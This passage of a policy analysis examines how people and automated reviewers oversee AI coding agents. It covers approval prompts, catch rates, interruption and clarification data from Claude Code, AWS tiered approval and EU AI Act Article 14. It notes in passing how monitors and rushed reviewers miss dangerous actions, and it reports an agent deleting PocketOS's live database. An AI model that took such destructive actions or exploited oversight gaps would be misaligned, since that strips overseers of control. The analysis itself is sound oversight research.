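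These changes can lower the human-involvement rate while stopping more dangerous actions. Suppose agents make 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. If people answer every prompt and perform as the testers did, they stop about 14 of the dangerous actions. An automated reviewer with the catch rate from the same experiment stops 89. The number of dangerous actions that run falls from about 86 to 11, even though people decide less than 1% of requests instead of all of them.

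People may also use agents more when they don't have to keep answering prompts. In this example, the number of requests could grow almost eightfold before the automated reviewer let through as many dangerous actions as the people did. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, and a similar increase in requests wouldn't cancel the benefit.

Switching to the automated reviewer would be a mistake for a team that reads its prompts properly. If its members catch 95 of the 100 dangerous actions, the switch would raise the number that get through from 5 to 11. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

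Neither outcome would necessarily affect a figure like Anthropic's 73%, because its broad definition of human involvement doesn't require a person to approve individual actions. If Anthropic counted only that kind of approval, the rate would fall sharply after the change for both the careless users and the careful team, even though the change makes the careless users safer and the careful team less safe.

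## How else can an agent be kept in check, and what should rules require?

People can also keep an agent in check by watching it and interrupting when something looks wrong, and an agent can stop by itself to ask a question. Anthropic measured both in Claude Code for a February 2026 study, and argues from the results that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action. In the study, experienced users interrupted Claude more often than new users did, but the results don't show that they stopped more dangerous actions.

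### Do experienced users supervise more closely?

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among users who have reached 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Interruptions become more common too, rising from 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9% for experienced users. (A turn is everything Claude does between a user's message and the moment it stops.)

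The Decoder concluded from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. This is also fair, since they interrupt only about 9% of turns. If interruptions were independent, the chance of at least one in a typical four-turn session would rise with experience from about 19% to about 31%.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A new user checks each action before it runs and so has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when something goes wrong. The February post calls this only "some form of active monitoring". Less than three weeks later, Anthropic told NIST that "Oversight has not decreased, it has moved", a stronger claim that the data don't support.

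The post's main gap is that it doesn't report how often users interrupt sessions that run without approval. Suppose an experienced user approves actions manually in 60% of her sessions and interrupts 15% of the turns in those sessions. If she never interrupts the other 40%, and all her sessions are equally long, her overall rate is 0.6 × 15% = 9%, the same as in Anthropic's data. Users could therefore interrupt 9% of turns overall even if nobody watched the sessions in which Claude needs no approval.

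### Other reasons for the increase

Anthropic mentions in a footnote that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Longer turns would also give them more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that Claude takes about 5 actions per message from a novice and about 12 per message from an expert. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, experienced users interrupt 0.75 times per 100 actions and new users once, even though experienced users interrupt more often per turn.

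This comparison is rough because the later study defines experts by their knowledge of the task, and someone with 750 sessions can still be new to a particular task.

Product settings probably explain part of the increase in automatic approval. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users who wanted it to work more independently from the start may have taken a while to change the setting. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most plans, so the 20% and 40% figures may no longer describe how people use the product.

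New and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. The analysis covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged at least about five sessions a day. Most people who try a coding agent probably never use it that much. Those who do may have been more willing from their first week to interrupt the agent and to skip approvals. Anthropic could check this by following the same users from their tenth session to their 750th.

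### What interruptions are for

Claude also classified 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

None of the groups in the published list is about stopping dangerous actions, though the list is incomplete and some of the corrections may have stopped one. A user who interrupts a stalled agent has at least been watching it. But most interruptions seem to be ordinary steering, so a higher interruption rate is weak evidence that people would catch a dangerous action.

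Some users interrupt an agent after seeing its plan, before it has changed any code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last tool call was a request to leave planning mode, although such requests make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Interrupting at this point is useful supervision, but it is closer to refusing approval than to watching an agent work.

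Users made most of their objections after the agent had finished its turn. They interrupted 4.5% of turns, but in about 46% they corrected the result, rejected it or reported that it didn't work. An objection at that point is soon enough to fix a badly written function, which the agent can rewrite, but too late to stop an email that has already been sent.

Survey data also provide little evidence that people who grant agents more autonomy compensate with other checks. Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as testing and planning. In 48 of 77 combinations of activity and type of action, developers who granted more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review. None of 110 comparisons showed a significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards.

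Although 57% of the developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, only 20% log or audit its actions. Logs and audits would let them check what happened while they weren't watching. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2%, so an agent's autonomy seems to depend more on who uses it than on the kind of work it does.

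### When Claude stops to ask

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification in 16.4% of turns, according to Anthropic. That is more than twice the rate on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupt. The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
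| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Only Claude's requests for approval, which make up 11% of the times it stops to ask something, resemble a permission prompt. On the most complex tasks, Claude asks questions in 16.4% of turns. If the same 11% share held there, it would stop for approval in about 1.8% of turns.

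These categories come from Claude's reading of 500,000 completed turns. Most turns presumably end because Claude has finished its work, yet finishing isn't on the list. Anthropic may have left those turns out, but if it didn't, some of the reasons may be guesses. In guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that when Claude has to make a judgement about every conversation, it will make one even if the conversation contains little evidence.

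Anthropic takes the higher rate of stopping on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The rate could also be higher because complex tasks take more actions. An agent with a 1% chance of stopping before each action, regardless of its uncertainty, would stop in 7.7% of turns with 8 actions and 16.5% of turns with 18 actions. These rates are quite close to the published figures.

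A better test would compare ambiguous requests where Claude asked first with similar ones where it went ahead without asking, and count how often it guessed wrong in the second group.

Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked far fewer questions. It asked for clarification in 3.0–3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%. Users therefore interrupted the agent more often than it stopped to ask, the opposite of Anthropic's result.

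The two studies may count different things. In Baumann and colleagues' example, Claude asks through a tool that shows the user a set of options, so their count may leave out questions that Claude writes as ordinary text. Their users are also volunteers working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging software. It will remain unclear whether Claude or the user stops the work more often until someone applies one definition to both sets of data.

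### Training an agent to be careful

An agent asks for help only if it recognises a reason to. In an example from Anthropic's letter to NIST, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. She wants to delete only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes every email that meets either condition. To prevent this, the agent would have to notice that the request could mean two things.

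Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when it is unsure what the user wants. It also suggests that agents pause before an action that is hard to undo and point this out, even if the user's instructions could already cover the action. Its examples are deleting a live database, deleting files in bulk and sending a message to a large mailing list. The pause can come from the model's training, a separate classifier in the product, or a tool description that marks the action as destructive.

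An advantage of trained caution over permission prompts is that the user has to answer only when the agent detects a problem. But Anthropic considers none of these methods fully reliable on its own, and the model can't always distinguish a test database from a live one.

Anthropic has tested whether models recognise consequential actions and whether monitoring systems catch the ones that models miss. It calls the coverage "meaningful but incomplete". Its letter gives no catch rates, so readers can't compare trained caution with human approval or automated review. A month later, an agent running on one of Anthropic's models deleted PocketOS's database, so training evidently doesn't always make a model pause before a consequential action.

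For this reason, Anthropic also recommends limits that apply whatever the model decides. For example, if an agent's login doesn't have permission to delete the live database, the data survives even when neither the model nor the user recognises the danger.

### Who makes which decisions?

Anthropic also recommends showing the user a plan before the work starts. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, Claude can read the project and ask questions, but it can't change any files until it has presented a plan. The plan helps only if it is short enough for the user to read.

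Reviewing plans suits the way people already divide work with Claude. For its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and commands to run. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when users controlled execution, and about 16 when Claude controlled planning.

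A person who makes planning decisions can catch an agent that is solving the wrong problem. But running a dangerous command is usually an execution decision. The kitchenware shop's manager might decide to remove old customer accounts, while the agent decides which records count as old and whether to make a copy first. When a permission prompt appears, she has to judge the kind of detail she left to the agent. This may be one reason people approve so many prompts.

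The percentages also give every decision equal weight. Choosing a name for a variable counts as much as choosing to overwrite a database, so the 80% of execution decisions that Claude makes may include very few that matter for safety.

Many users want agents to check in at certain points in the work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. *Hedwig* (2026), a study of oversight for coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that programmers want agents to check in for reasons other than risk.

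### Should approval be mandatory?

Anthropic argues that it is too early for governments to prescribe how people must supervise agents. It says requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wants to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. The later experiment in which testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands supports its doubts about approval.

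It doesn't show that monitoring works better. Speed is a serious problem for monitoring because a person can't interrupt an action that takes effect before they have read it. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and PocketOS lost its data in a single call.

Very long turns are hard to monitor too, because few people will watch a screen throughout. In early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Anthropic told NIST that agents lose much of their efficiency if a person has to approve everything. It sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in what rules require.

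The best reply is that deployers can give people more time to intervene. Besides delaying outgoing emails, the kitchenware shop could have the agent work on a copy of the database, so that an employee can inspect the result before it replaces the original. A rule based on the ability to intervene would have to cover such delays and copies, because a stop button would satisfy the rule's wording but do little against a fast mistake.

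Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends requiring approval for some actions only. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers:

- **Autonomous:** low-risk, reversible actions run without review.
- **Notify:** medium-risk actions run, and the operator is made aware of them.
- **Approve:** high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval.

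AWS advises customers to enforce the tiers in software that sits between the agent and its tools, so that the agent can't skip a required approval. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The customer also records who decided, when and why. A regulator could make the approval tier compulsory.

Limiting approval to irreversible actions would remove most prompts from coding. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8% irreversible actions, a coding session with 40 actions would produce about one prompt every three sessions, plus any for high-risk reversible actions. The kitchenware shop would benefit much less, because its agent ends most complaints with an email, which can't be undone. With 300 complaints a day, an employee who spent half a minute on each email would need two and a half hours to approve them, and most of the emails could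 do very little damage.

The shop could require approval only for emails that contain personal data or promise money. That would be sensible, but someone would have to judge the risk of each type of email, which a rule based on irreversibility alone was supposed to avoid.

A stronger objection is that reviewers may approve irreversible actions as automatically as they approve everything else. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem for agents that ask only about consequential actions. Supporters of mandatory approval can reply that people may read prompts more carefully when they see few of them and each contains enough information. The evidence is mixed. Fuller prompts raised the catch rate in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but fewer prompts didn't improve decisions in Yan's experiment.

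AWS also recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, which could make their reviews less reliable. A persuasive explanation could probably mislead a busy employee as easily as it could mislead Anthropic's automated reviewer, which isn't given the agent's explanations.

The two companies' views overlap. Anthropic told NIST that approval of individual actions remains "an important backstop", and AWS warns against applying the same oversight to every action. They differ mainly on whether to decide in advance which actions need approval. Deciding in advance seems better for actions that are both irreversible and seriously harmful if wrong, because an interruption would usually come too late and pausing for approval does little harm. There is little evidence that mandatory approval would help with other actions.

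Another option is automated monitoring, which doesn't depend on a person noticing a problem in time. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes systems that follow an agent's work as it happens and either halt it or call in a person. Monitoring would be stricter when the stakes are high, actions are hard to undo, or the agent can choose freely among many tools. However, Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of the agent, and that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures.

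### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law already has a rule on human oversight, and it is closer to Anthropic's position than to mandatory approval. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

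- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

None of this requires a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for some police and border uses.

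Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as well as safety components in certain regulated products. The kitchenware shop's refund agent probably wouldn't be high-risk, but one that sorted the shop's job applications probably would be. Most coding agents wouldn't be high-risk either, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to much of the activity that Anthropic measured.

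It doesn't apply yet, either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the listed areas, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The best objection to Article 14 is that knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, including 65 who work on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These 65 should be especially aware of the dangers, yet they reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Of all respondents, 63% also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding.

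The law requires more than awareness. People must also be able to override and stop the system, and a separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These are reasonable safeguards for a system that gives a recruiter a score to consider, but they are weaker for an agent that has already emailed a rejection to the applicant. To make oversight of such an agent effective, the provider would probably have to add a delay or an approval step, neither of which Article 14 mentions.

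### What each rule would need to measure

The published human-involvement and interruption rates can't show whether a company meets any of these standards in a useful way. An interruption rate of 9% would be excellent if people interrupted exactly the turns that needed it, but poor if 30% of turns needed it. A regulator would need different measurements for each rule.

| Rule | Measurement needed |
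|---|---|
| People can monitor and intervene | The share of planted dangerous actions that the person on duty stops before they take effect |
| A person approves every irreversible action | The share of irreversible actions that ran without approval, and the share of planted dangerous requests that reviewers refuse |
| An automated monitor halts the agent | The monitor's catch rate, its false-alarm rate and how long it takes to halt the agent |
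| Overseers can resist automation bias (Article 14) | How often overseers accept a wrong output, compared with how often people make the same error without the system |

A company could test monitoring with a drill like Anthropic's experiment, except that the employee would watch a running agent instead of answering prompts. The agent would attempt a harmless imitation of a dangerous action, and the company would record whether the employee stopped it in time. The drill should come at an ordinary moment, since people who expect a test will watch more closely.

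To check whether a rule requiring approval for irreversible actions is working, someone would also have to examine a random sample of the actions that ran without approval. If the software wrongly labels a permanent deletion as reversible, the request never reaches a reviewer, so the mistake doesn't lower the reviewers' catch rate.

Measuring automation bias requires a comparison group. Suppose recruiters working alone wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, but reject 25% of equally suitable applicants whom an agent has marked as unsuitable. The agent's advice has then added 15 percentage points to their error rate. Article 14 doesn't set a limit for this difference, so a regulator would have to decide how much is acceptable.
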